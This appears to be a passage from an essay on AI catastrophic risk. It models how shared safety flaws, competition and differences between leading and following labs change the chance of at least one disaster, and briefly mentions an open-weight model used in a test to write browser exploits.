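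The risks are not really independent, since actors copy each other's methods, train on each other's outputs and start from the same open-weight models. A flaw in a common safety technique could affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a flaw exists, and that each actor has a 10% chance of disaster if it does and no chance otherwise. Each actor's own risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed 10%, however many actors there are. If the risks were independent, that chance would approach 100% as the number of actors grew.

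| Actors | Chance of at least one disaster, independent risks | Chance of at least one disaster, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% |
| 14 | 13% | 8% |
| 36 | 30% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |

If the risk comes from a shared flaw, the total chance of a disaster can never exceed 10%, and it is about 8% with 14 actors. Cutting the number of actors from 50 to 14 would then help much less than finding and fixing the flaw. If the flaw does exist, however, 50 actors would have about five disasters on average.

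Competition can raise the total risk above the figure that assumes actors are independent. If it led every actor to spend less on safety, so that *p* rose from 1% to 2%, 50 actors would have a 64% chance of at least one disaster. An early accident could lower the total risk by frightening governments into stopping everyone else.

Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. The lab with the most capable model in the world can cause harm that nobody else can, and no one has a better AI to defend against it. An actor 31 months behind faces defenders with much stronger systems. Suppose five leading labs have a risk of 2% each and 45 followers have a risk of 0.1% each. The total risk is 9.6% from the leaders alone and only 13.6% with the followers included. If the followers are instead careless and have a risk of 2% each, while the leaders reduce theirs to 0.5% each, the total is 61%, nearly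 all of it from the followers.

Which of these is more realistic depends on whether models that were once at the frontier are still dangerous. *California SB 53* applies only to the largest developers, but its findings warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Hacking already provides some evidence for this. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

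Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can try the same thing, so the danger from this kind of misuse depends little on how many actors can train a model. That number matters more for accidents in training and for agreements to stop it.
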